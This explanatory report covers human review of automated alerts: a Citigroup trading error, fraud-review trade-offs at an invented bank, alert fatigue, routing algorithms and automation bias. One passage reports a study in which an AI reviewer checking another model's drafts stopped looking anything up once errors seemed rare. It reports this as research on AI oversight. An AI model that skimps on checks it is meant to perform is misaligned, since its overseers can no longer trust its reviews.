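Automatic stops at Citigroup's London trading firm stopped most of a mistaken order from being carried out. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK. The trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the dollar value. One unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

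The trader checked one field, which should have shown the total value. But a data feed was down, so the software had replaced the missing price with −1. Multiplying 58 million units by −1 gave −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings. It showed 18 at a time, so reading them all would have meant scrolling through about 40 screens. The warning about the order's total size gave no amount, only a message that market data was missing. It was at the bottom of the list, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The trader could cancel everything or click "Override soft warnings", and chose the override. A last window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

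| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Other controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| They could still trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Original total | 349 | $444bn |

The two regulators count the hard blocks differently. The FCA reports that two limits, $2 billion and 200 million shares for any single stock, together stopped 58 orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of large banks and investment firms, counts 65 hard-block warnings among the 711. Both counts can be right if seven orders broke both limits and so produced two warnings each, though neither regulator explains the difference in its notice. The FCA's total of $255 billion blocked includes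 the seven orders that failed for unrelated reasons.

The firm avoided a far worse loss because the trading program was set to spread the sale over the rest of the day, a delay that nobody had designed as a safeguard. In the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled, the program sold only $1.4 billion, less than 1% of what it had received. Share prices in Europe fell sharply for a few minutes, and the mistake cost Citigroup $48 million.

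The staff responsible for catching such errors missed this one. The usual team was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the warnings appeared. Staff on the replacement desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. When prices fell, they phoned other desks and searched the news for the cause. A separate team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, and followed up four hours later. The trader noticed the error at 9:07 because a risk screen showed a large short position instead of the expected long one, and cancelled the order after several attempts.

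A hard block on the total value would have prevented all of this without getting in the way of ordinary work. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and its limit in 2022 was $4 billion. The London order was 111 times that limit, while the intended sale was about one-seventieth of it. London added the same limit 11 days after the incident. It also tightened a control that suspends trading in a stock after a large price move. Staff had raised the control's threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it.

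Hard blocks can cause problems when they stop only some of a set of linked orders. In an earlier incident at the same firm, in May 2018, a client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required a purchase and a matching sale at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw that the purchase had been rejected, split it up and resubmitted 2 million shares without a price limit, but they noticed the rejected sale only after the auction had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price and cost the firm $2.7 million. The software should block or release linked orders together.

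### Whether a person should decide at all

The Citigroup case gives some support to both sides of the argument over human decisions, because the trader dismissed the warnings but later discovered the error. The argument against human decisions is that a reviewer who sees only alerts can clear a case but cannot add one that the monitor missed. Since reviewers sometimes clear real fraud by mistake, a system with reviewers will stop less fraud than one that acts on every alert.

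*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models this for defence against cyberattacks. In the model, three detectors together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Reviewers uphold 90% of the real alerts they see and 5% of the false ones. Software acts on every alert that nobody reviews.

| Share of alerts reviewed | Probability of acting on an attack | Probability of acting on a harmless event |
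|---:|---:|---:|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

Full review nearly eliminates false alarms but lets through more attacks. The simulation assumes that 2% of events are attacks. Among 10,000 events, moving from 12% to full review would miss about 17 more attacks and avoid nearly 1,170 wrongful interventions, or almost 70 for each extra attack missed. That trade may be easier to justify when the interventions suspend accounts than when they only block log-ins, since wrongly blocking 70 log-ins might be acceptable to stop one attack.

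The loss in detection comes entirely from the rule for unreviewed alerts. If those alerts expired without action, as they do under the Pix rules, reviewing 12% of alerts would stop only about 11% of attacks, while full review would still stop 88.5%, so more review would greatly improve detection. Whether human review helps therefore depends on what happens to the alerts people don't reach.

Aljumaily and colleagues recommend an intermediate amount of review, but their formulas alone do not support this. Detection and false alarms both fall linearly as review increases, so if each mistake and each review has a fixed cost, the best amount is either none or as much as possible. An intermediate amount makes sense if some alerts deserve review more than others, but in the model reviewers see a random selection of alerts and are equally accurate however many they handle. The model also assumes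 that automatic action always works, and all its values are illustrative.

The invented bank can work out which alerts deserve review by comparing it with automatic refusal. Using the symbols from the rule for worthwhile reviews, refusing without review is better when

> p·(1 − r)·L + c > (1 − p)·(1 − w)·h

The left side is the fraud a reviewer would miss plus the cost of the review, and the right side is the harm to genuine customers a reviewer would prevent. With the earlier values, the threshold is p = 12.5%. Payments with p below 0.9% should go through, those between 0.9% and 12.5% should go to a reviewer, and software should refuse the rest. If reviewers caught 90% of fraud instead of 70%, the upper threshold would rise to about 29%.

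Automatically refusing all 620 payments above threshold B would gain the bank €95,000 a day, compared with €80,150 if people reviewed them. But the software would refuse 500 genuine payments a day, while reviewers would refuse 15. Human review would gain more if each wrongful refusal does more than about €81 of harm, and few banks can measure that harm precisely enough to rely on the difference.

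### What experiments with people and AI have found

Experiments give the sceptics some support. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and the combination did better in tasks that involved creating content.

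Adding the AI usually helped when people were better at the task, but adding people usually made results worse when the AI was better. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. This is probably because people who know a task well can also tell when to ignore the AI.

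This is a reason not to use a single policy for all fraud alerts. Software may be better at recognising a stolen card from hundreds of details, while people may be better at judging an unusual business payment after a phone call. A bank can test this by comparing decisions on the same past cases made by the monitor alone, by reviewers who do not see its score, and by reviewers who do.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2025 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, tested how to divide online fact-checking between people and AI. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight and made less effort when it was confident. The best policy automated the cases in which the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from automation, because showing people the prediction barely improved their decisions. However, fact-checkers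 do not face criminals who adapt to the system, and a wrong answer in the experiment could not leave someone unable to pay the rent, as a wrong fraud decision can.

### Reasons to keep a person

Defenders of human review reply that the person may have information the machine lacks, but this argument applies only when the reviewer has or can get such information. At Citigroup, only the trader knew that the order should have been $58 million, and a fraud analyst who phones the customer may learn something just as decisive. A reviewer who spends six minutes looking at the same fields the model used has little to add.

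Fairness is a separate reason to involve a person, however accurate the system is. Someone accused of fraud can reasonably expect to hear why and to have another person consider their answer. A customer who travels or sends money abroad may also trigger the same false alert repeatedly, so an error rate that looks small to the bank is large for them. A quick explanation and a phone line to someone who can reverse the decision would do more for fairness than reviewing every alert beforehand, because most customers never learn that such a review took place. The FCA expects something similar of British banks that delay payments, and says they will probably need branch staff or a phone service to answer customers.

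The strongest practical reason for human review is that software repeats its mistakes. Suppose an update at the invented bank assigns a high risk score to every payment to a new tax office account. Automatic refusal would stop thousands of tax payments before the complaints reached anyone who could correct the rule. A reviewer would probably recognise the tax office by the third alert. The cyber-defence model omits this benefit because it treats each review as separate, so clearing one false alert never prevents the next. The benefit depends on whether the reviewer can report the pattern to someone who can change the rule.

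### Automating clear cases and checking a sample

Those reasons do not require a person to decide every case. The bank could let software handle the clearest ones and have people check a sample. Suppose 60 of the daily frauds are among the 100 highest-scoring payments. Automatic refusal would be better than review for these payments unless a wrongful refusal did more than about €475 of harm. That leaves much more room for error than the €81 threshold for refusing all 620 automatically. It would also free ten hours of reviewers' time for less obvious cases.

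Reviewers would then phone a random 20 of the 100 customers each day, and about eight of the payments should be genuine. If a faulty update raised that number to 12, one day's calls might not show it, but the five-day total would be about 60 instead of 40, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The tax office fault would show up sooner, because several customers would describe the same problem. The bank should also let any refused customer ask for a person straight away, since a random sample helps only the customers it includes.

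Audits find mistakes after the harm has begun, so they suit actions that last minutes and affect one payment. They are also less useful when it takes days to learn whether a decision was right, as Deng's simulations of automatic approval showed. When an account may need to be suspended, the bank could let software hold outgoing payments for a few hours but require a person to approve anything longer. If nobody has reviewed the case by then, the hold should end for low-scoring accounts, and high-scoring ones should go to a senior reviewer, so that a staff shortage never turns a temporary hold into a permanent suspension.

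## Preventing alert fatigue

At the invented bank's threshold A, more than 92% of alerts are false, so about one run of 20 alerts in five contains no fraud. After such a run, a reviewer may clear the next alert too quickly and let a real fraud through. This is alert fatigue, and it may happen because there are too many alerts, because reviewers have learned to distrust them, because rare things are hard to spot, or because people get tired over a shift. A bank needs to know which cause it is dealing with, since a break helps a tired reviewer but not one who has good reason to think the alerts are usually wrong.

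### Measuring fatigue

Ndichu and colleagues, in a May 2026 survey of 119 works on screening security alerts, define alert fatigue by three measures. The first is the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts left without a decision. The second is the false positive rate, which they define as the share of harmless alerts that analysts label as attacks, so it measures the analysts' mistakes rather than the monitor's. The third is how far analysts' accuracy has fallen since the start of the shift. Fatigue sets in when any of these passes a limit suited to the organisation.

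A bank could meet all three limits even if its reviewers stopped no fraud. Suppose it flags 1,500 payments a day, of which 150 are fraudulent. Fresh reviewers refuse 70% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly refuse 3% of the genuine ones, so about 94% of their decisions are correct. If exhausted reviewers cleared every flagged payment, 90% of their decisions would still be correct, and the uninvestigated rate and false positive rate would both be zero.

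The figure to watch is the share of real frauds that reviewers clear as legitimate, broken down by hour of the shift and type of alert. Victims' later reports reveal many of these mistakes, and test cases planted among the alerts can reveal others.

### Too many alerts

The survey's figure of about 0.01% of alerts linked to real attacks comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* by Yang, Chen and colleagues. They studied the security team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research centre with over 17,000 users. From December 2020 to July 2022, the centre's network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts, of which 1,114 belonged to successful attacks. But 1,101 of those came from a single break-in, and the other 13 came from two other attacks. Without that break-in, the share would have been about one in a million. The figure is a poor basis for planning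 elsewhere because it depends mostly on how many alerts one attack sets off.

It also doesn't mean the monitor was wrong 99.99% of the time. At least 27% of the alerts were attack attempts that failed. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the monitor correctly detected what it was looking for but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%.

Software handled 45% of the alerts automatically, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. Even if all nine worked every day, each would have had over 1,500 alerts a day, so the team cannot have examined most of them properly.

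In the large break-in, the attacker got into a server at 3:42 a.m., and the first alert came two minutes later. An analyst recognised the attack and cut off the server at 7:11. Overload may explain some of the delay, but so may the smaller night staff. Over 20 years, the centre discovered most of its attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m.

*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker et al., 2017) analysed how primary care clinicians responded to reminders in patients' electronic records. The likelihood of accepting a reminder dropped by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The study found no effect of workload itself.

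The 30% figure probably doesn't apply to fraud teams, because reminders interrupt a doctor who is treating a patient, while reviewing alerts is a fraud reviewer's main job. The effect of repetition is more likely to apply. A reviewer who has cleared the same customer's monthly transfer abroad five times may hardly read the sixth alert.

### Distrust after false alarms

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes a laboratory experiment in which students did a task while alarms sounded. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so those in the 25% group answered roughly a quarter of their alarms. A fraud reviewer who did the same at threshold A would take only 7% of alerts seriously.

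Professionals with more information can do much better. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 warnings of possible collisions, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring true ones or responding to them more slowly. They could see the aircraft for themselves and often acted before the warning came.

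Fraud reviewers are more like the controllers when they can see a customer's history and phone the customer, and more like the students when they see only a score and three fields. Giving reviewers better information may therefore reduce the harm from false alerts, even if there are just as many of them.

Security staff report reasons to distrust their alerts. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), 14 of the 20 staff surveyed agreed that their tools frequently reported events that had not happened, and two disagreed. In interviews with 21 staff at seven operations centres, people attributed most "false positives" to legitimate activity that set off an alert (benign triggers). These are opinions from a small sample that managers helped to recruit, so they don't show how often distrust led anyone to miss an attack.

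In 2013, the retailer Target's new $1.6 million detection system found the malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card data. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's security staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the alarm. They add that many security teams avoid automatic responses because false alarms could disrupt the business, so distrust of alarms can lead staff to switch off automatic safeguards as well as ignore warnings.

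### Rare targets

People overlook rare things even when they have time and trust the system. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) report the same effect in a working hospital. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to normal screening over nine months, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

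The effect is probably weaker in fraud review, because reviewers read records instead of searching an image, and 7% to 19% of the invented bank's alerts are real fraud, while well under 1% of screening mammograms show cancer. But a lower threshold makes fraud rarer among the alerts, which could undo some of its benefit. Threshold A beat threshold B by about €18,000 a day, assuming reviewers refuse 70% of the frauds they see under either. If A's extra false alerts lowered its share below about 59%, B would be better.

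The effect should be strongest when reviewers check unflagged payments. Among the 10,000 payments just below the 1,500-alert setting, only one in 500 is fraudulent. If reviewers missed 30% of the frauds in their sample, the bank would estimate that 420 frauds a month were getting through in that group instead of the true 600. To correct for this, the bank could mix known frauds into the sample, as Evans and colleagues did with cancers, and measure how many the reviewers find.

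### Tiredness and breaks

The evidence on tiredness is mixed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms read continuously.

A much larger trial, covering 1.2 million women, found no benefit from changing the order in which mammograms were read. In British breast screening, two people read each batch. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2016) reports what happened when the second reader worked through some batches in reverse, so that the two would be tired at different points. This should have increased detection if tiredness caused many misses, but readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87%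 with the usual one.

Fraud reviewers spend about six minutes on an alert and may break up their reading with phone calls, so their work is less monotonous than reading films. The invented bank could measure the effect of fatigue directly by assigning alerts at random, so that tired and fresh reviewers got the same mix. Under threshold A, reviewers would see about 53 frauds a day in the first third of their shifts and as many in the last third. If they refused 70% of frauds in the first third and 60% in the last, about a week of alerts would usually be enough to show the difference. The bank would then have to wait for victims to report the frauds that reviewers had cleared.

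If tiredness turns out to matter, breaks are a simple remedy. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had men watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. Men who watched continuously missed more jumps after the first half-hour, but those who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests kept up their performance. That task was far duller than fraud review, so half-hour rests would be excessive for a bank.

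Rotating reviewers between kinds of work might help in a similar way, but it can create more handovers. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts are most fatigued at handovers, when they may also lose the context of a case. Citigroup's 711 warnings appeared just after a handover. A reviewer should therefore finish an open case before changing tasks.

### Removing alerts nobody can act on

A bank can reduce overload, distrust and rarity together by removing alerts that never lead to action. At the research centre, security firms hired to test its defences triggered 2.7 million alerts. Another 1.4 million arose because the centre hosted partner organisations' websites on its own network. The team could have excluded many of these alerts in advance by configuring the monitor to recognise legitimate tests and websites, but it had not documented all of them.

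Another 2.6 million alerts were mostly about the monitor failing to record something. A security analyst can do little about these, but deleting them would be dangerous because they show where the monitoring has gaps. They should go to the engineers who maintain the logs, grouped into a single open fault.

Staff can notice an alert from a specific rule even among thousands of others. After an intruder used the centre's computers to mine cryptocurrency, the team wrote a rule to detect mining. When someone later used an internal account to do the same, the monitor raised one relevant alert among nearly 25,000 others that day, and the team caught it.

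Many organisations instead add a second program that filters alerts after the monitor raises them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on designing less noisy detection rules, repeats the criticism that such filters are "end of pipe" solutions, because they do nothing to stop the monitor from raising so many poor alerts. Filtering can still give good results. Ndichu and colleagues describe a system that reduced false alerts by 53% on a company's own data. A co-author of the survey helped build that system, but colleagues without that conflict graded the evidence.

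According to the survey, filters in live use typically have to suppress less than 2% of real attacks. At the invented bank's 1,500-alert setting, 2% would be three frauds a day, of which reviewers would have stopped about two. The bank would lose about €2,100 a day from missing those two, while each false alert removed would save about €6.50 in review time and wrongful refusals. The filter would therefore have to remove more than about 320 false alerts a day to be worthwhile, before counting any improvement in the reviewers' attention.

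### Grouping and ranking

In the research centre's large break-in, 1,100 of the 1,101 alerts concerned the same server, while an average machine there produced 0.14 alerts in four hours. Grouping the alerts by machine would have produced one obviously abnormal case, but in a plain list they were 6% of that day's alerts. A bank can likewise group alerts by receiving account. In the Pix case described earlier, one reviewer who saw four mules forwarding money to one account would need far less time than four reviewers who each saw one transfer.

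DeepCASE, a more elaborate system, summarises the events just before each security alert and groups alerts with similar sequences, so an analyst can judge each group instead of each alert. According to Ndichu and colleagues, it reduced analysts' work by about 90% on data that included a real company's alerts. It needs a history before it is useful, and an attacker might add harmless-looking events to get an attack into a harmless group. One mistaken label could also dismiss hundreds of alerts, so a second person should check the labels of large groups.

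Grouping alerts can destroy evidence if the system keeps only a summary. The research centre's monitor combined repeated scans by one attacker into a single alert and left out which machines the attacker had scanned. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of the alerts. Searching the network's connection logs raised the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000, but the centre deletes those logs after two years. A grouped alert should keep a link to every event in it.

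Other systems group events by cause. They trace an alert back to the attacker's point of entry and then forward to everything the attacker touched. Rao (2024) points out in *After the Breach* that these systems assume the logs contain every event. A bank tracing money also has incomplete records once the money moves to another bank.

There is little field evidence for ranking alerts by expected gain, so the case for it rests mainly on the arithmetic in the earlier section. Of the six ranking studies that Ndichu and colleagues present as representative, four used simulations or public test data. Yang and colleagues found that rare combinations of alerts on one machine distinguished all three attacks they could test, but they already knew which machines the attackers had used.

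Ranking can also make fatigue worse late in the day. In anti-money-laundering work, where alerts can wait, a team that starts each morning with the highest-scoring alerts reaches the least promising ones when it is most tired and has gone longest without finding anything. The bank could mix some high-scoring alerts into the afternoon's work.

### Suppression rules that hide new events

A suppression rule keeps certain alerts from reviewers, usually because earlier ones were harmless. But it can also hide something new, as U.S. Bank's 90-day rule could.

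Suppressing alerts only for the harmless behaviour is safer than exempting the customer. Suppose a customer's monthly €900 payment to a landlord abroad keeps raising alerts. The bank could suppress alerts on payments of up to €1,000 a month to that landlord. If a thief took over the account and paid someone else, the monitor would still raise an alert.

The bank can test a proposed rule on past alerts and count the frauds it would have hidden. If it finds none among 50 alerts, the true share of frauds could still be nearly 6%. The bank needs about 330 alerts without a fraud to be 95% confident that the share is below 0.9%, the level at which a review pays for itself. A single customer will never produce that many, so the bank has to test the same type of rule across many customers.

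Suppression rules also stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. The most persistent "attacker" at the research centre, active on 573 days, was a test program that a member of the security team had set up without documenting it. Each suppression rule should have an owner, a written reason and an end date, and reviewers should see a small random sample of the alerts it hides.

Suppressed alerts should also stay on record. A month before the large break-in, the same attacker had scanned the centre's network on five days, triggering five alerts. There were millions of such scans, too many for analysts to investigate, but software could have attached those five alerts to the first one from the night of the attack, giving the analyst a stronger reason to act.

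### Sending each alert to the right reviewer

Most fraud teams give an alert to whoever is free. Routing algorithms try to choose someone better suited to the case, or assign it to software. The simplest approach sends people the cases the model is least certain about. This ignores whether a person would do any better, so a method called learning to defer also estimates how likely the person is to be right.

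Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, extend this to a team whose members can each handle a limited number of cases. Their method, DeCCaF, works as follows:

1. A model learns from past alerts how likely a new one is to be fraud.
2. Another model learns from the reviewers' past decisions how likely each reviewer is to judge a given case correctly. It needs only one reviewer's decision per case, which is what a bank normally has.
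3. For each batch of alerts, such as a day's work, the system lists every option for every alert: approve automatically, refuse automatically, or send to a particular reviewer. Each option has an estimated probability of being correct.
4. A solver picks one option per alert so that the total is as high as possible and each reviewer gets the number of cases set for them. (The printed formula says to minimise the total, but the text makes clear that the aim is to maximise it.)

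In training, costly mistakes count for more than cheap ones. The solver considers the whole batch because choosing the best reviewer for one alert at a time can waste a good reviewer. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more alert:

| | Ana is right | Ben is right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stolen password | 95% | 90% |
| Customer talked into paying | 90% | 60% |

Ana is the better reviewer. If the stolen-password case arrives first and goes to her, Ben gets the scam case, and the team can expect 1.55 correct decisions out of two. If Ben takes the password case and Ana takes the scam, the team can expect 1.80.

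Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones, using nine simulated reviewers and six scenarios with different alert rates and costs of error. On average, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4%. In the two scenarios closest to the invented bank, where a wrongful refusal costs about 6% as much as a missed fraud, the cost was 15% and 9% lower than with random assignment. In another scenario, where wrongful refusals cost almost nothing, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

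An earlier test by some of the same researchers gave a less encouraging result. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) published a dataset of decisions by 50 simulated fraud analysts because they could find no suitable public data on real ones. Some of the simulated analysts relied heavily on the model's score, some considered only a few details, and some were more likely to wrongly refuse older customers. The researchers created 300 test scenarios by varying the batch size, the number of cases analysts could take, and the number of analysts absent.

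With mixed teams, random assignment beat both methods that modelled individual analysts, in every combination of settings. The cost of errors was 746 to 768 with random assignment, 765 to 790 with the other two methods, and 918 with the model alone. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to show which ones each analyst tends to miss. Modelling individual analysts did help when everyone on the team made errors that followed simple patterns.

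Both tests used the same base data and similar costs of error, so the benefit of routing seems to depend a good deal on how the reviewers behave and how the method models them. Neither test shows how real reviewers behave. The FiFAR team says that its simulated analysts cannot replace real people and that a working system would need decisions from real analysts.

Collecting those decisions takes time. DeCCaF's training data included about 2,900 decisions per reviewer, or 48 shifts' work at the invented bank. If 10% of alerts were fraud, these would include about 290 frauds, of which the reviewer would have missed perhaps 87. So few misses are little evidence for learning which kinds of fraud each person overlooks, and that evidence goes out of date as fraud changes.

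Routing can also be unfair to good reviewers. If Ana gets all the difficult scams, her error rate will rise, and her manager may conclude she has become worse at the job. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases and judging performance on those. The random cases would also provide new training data.

### Routing that allows for tiredness

DeCCaF limits how many cases each reviewer gets but assumes that reviewers are as accurate on their last case as on their first. In April 2026, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues published FALCON, a method that drops this assumption. It keeps a running count of the cases sent to a person, excluding those the AI handles. FALCON models the person's accuracy as rising with this count during a short warm-up, then falling along an S-shaped curve to a minimum.

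Each case sent to the reviewer therefore makes them slightly less reliable on later ones. FALCON learns when to send a case despite this effect, through trial and error over many simulated sessions. The organisation sets a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases that people handle, and training penalises FALCON for going outside these limits. Once trained, FALCON sends people difficult cases while they are fresh and leaves more to the AI as they tire.

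The researchers tested FALCON on four sets of images, including tissue samples and everyday objects, in sessions of 100 or 200 images. Its accuracy, averaged over every possible division of work between person and AI, was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. On the everyday objects, the lead was about four points when the simulated people tired quickly.

All the people in these tests were simulated, and some tired very quickly. On the everyday objects, their accuracy fell as low as 40% to 50%, a far steeper decline than the 12 points in the 1997 radiology study. FALCON also did best in a test with the radiologists' curve, but that test used simulated people too, looking at tissue samples. None of the tests involved fraud, where a reviewer can phone the customer and a criminal might learn what time of day the software makes more of the decisions.

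FALCON also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session, so it cannot show whether a break would work better than handing cases to the AI. If a bank used FALCON, a customer whose payment raised an alert late in a shift would be more likely to get an automatic decision, even if the bank's policy said that people decide on alerts. Sending the case to a fresh colleague, or giving the tired reviewer an earlier break, would keep the decision with a person.

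## Keeping reviewers from simply agreeing with the machine

Even a well-rested reviewer with a short queue can trust the machine too much, an error called automation bias. Suppose the invented bank's monitor flags a genuine €1,000 payment to a builder. The file beside the score lists a new payee, a new phone and an unusually large amount, and the reviewer refuses the payment without looking further. Or a thief's payment scores just above the threshold, and the reviewer clears it because the score is low for an alert.

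At threshold A, the bank's reviewers refuse 70% of the 160 frauds they see each day and 3% of the 2,000 genuine payments. If low scores reassured them so much that they refused only 60% of the frauds, the bank would lose another €16,000 a day. If alarming files led them to refuse 6% of the genuine payments, they would wrongly refuse another 60 customers a day, adding €3,000 of harm at €50 each.

### Why a better monitor gets less checking

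Checking a recommendation takes the same effort whether it is right or wrong, and the more accurate the monitor, the less often a check finds an error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how this affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked another model's drafts against company financial statements and could look up to nine lines. It caught none of the faulty drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine. When the researchers told it truthfully how often the drafts were wrong, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. It switched between the two at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%.

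This shows how checking can collapse even without tiredness, though it isn't direct evidence about people. If human reviewers behaved the same way, they would stop checking too early for the bank, since a review there pays for itself once the chance of fraud passes 0.9%. The bank gets most of the benefit of a check, while the reviewer makes the effort. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis in which Bastani and Cachon found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. The remaining errors also become rarer and so easier to miss.

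*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people noticed more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

Upgrading the monitor can therefore leave more mistakes in the final decisions. Suppose 5% of its recommendations are wrong and reviewers correct 90% of those. Out of 1,000 decisions, five remain wrong. If a new version is wrong only 1% of the time but reviewers correct just 20% of its errors, eight remain wrong. The new version reduces mistakes in the final decisions only if reviewers correct more than half of its errors.

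Bank leaders have begun to worry that reviewers will simply agree with the machine, according to Crosman's *Another potential AI problem* (2026). Reviewers can't be relied on to notice when they are doing this. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports interviews in which some users of AI agents had deliberately checked less when little was at stake, but others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One said that an AI's reference to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

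### Three experiments with wrong recommendations

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Data Science Review in 2026, reports an experiment in which 2,784 online workers were asked to check values that an AI had supposedly extracted from company emissions reports. The researchers had prepared the values themselves. Each participant saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, in which four of the values were wrong. They randomly varied whether the first three values were all right or all wrong, whether participants had to enter a correct value for each one they rejected, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a small bonus.

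Having to type a correction made people let more errors through but also reject fewer correct values. Accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between participants. The extra step is therefore a problem mainly where missed errors do more harm than unnecessary corrections. Neither the bonus nor the first three values had a clear effect.

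The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of misspelled figures and 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the rules about which emissions counted. A fraud reviewer may likewise spot a wrong account number but accept a wrong interpretation of a customer's behaviour.

Participants who had expressed more favourable views of AI a week earlier let more errors through. Attitude toward AI was the strongest predictor of performance, though fewer than half of the participants had answered the survey about it. The experiment also can't show what happens when errors are rare, because more than half of the scored values were wrong.

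The second experiment, from *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), tested 1,339 Greek teachers. Each saw one piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of the five answers were correct. The work deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had, then asked all of them for their own mark.

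| Mark shown | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 when the work deserved 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 5 when the work deserved 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. Without that adjustment, the averages differed by about 14%. When the mark was too generous, the label had no detectable effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

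Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up 1.4 points away from the fair one on average, even though they had a checklist that practically gave the answer. Most of the error therefore had nothing to do with AI. People stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A bank would have much the same problem if a junior colleague wrote the recommendations.

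Teachers in the grading study generally rated the AI as less able and less fair than a colleague, but still deferred to its harsh marks. A flag resembles a harsh mark, so reviewers may also defer to the monitor when it wrongly suspects a customer. Hiring sceptics may not help much either. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou says in Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026). The effect was clearest among younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

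The third experiment found a different failure. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had done in a maths test. Participants chose to get estimates from either an algorithm or another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to accept the estimates, while the other could change them.

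Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimates. Letting them change the estimates raised this by seven percentage points and made them more confident in the result. But their final predictions were slightly worse, missing the pupil's true rank by an average of 18.0 percentile points instead of 17.4.

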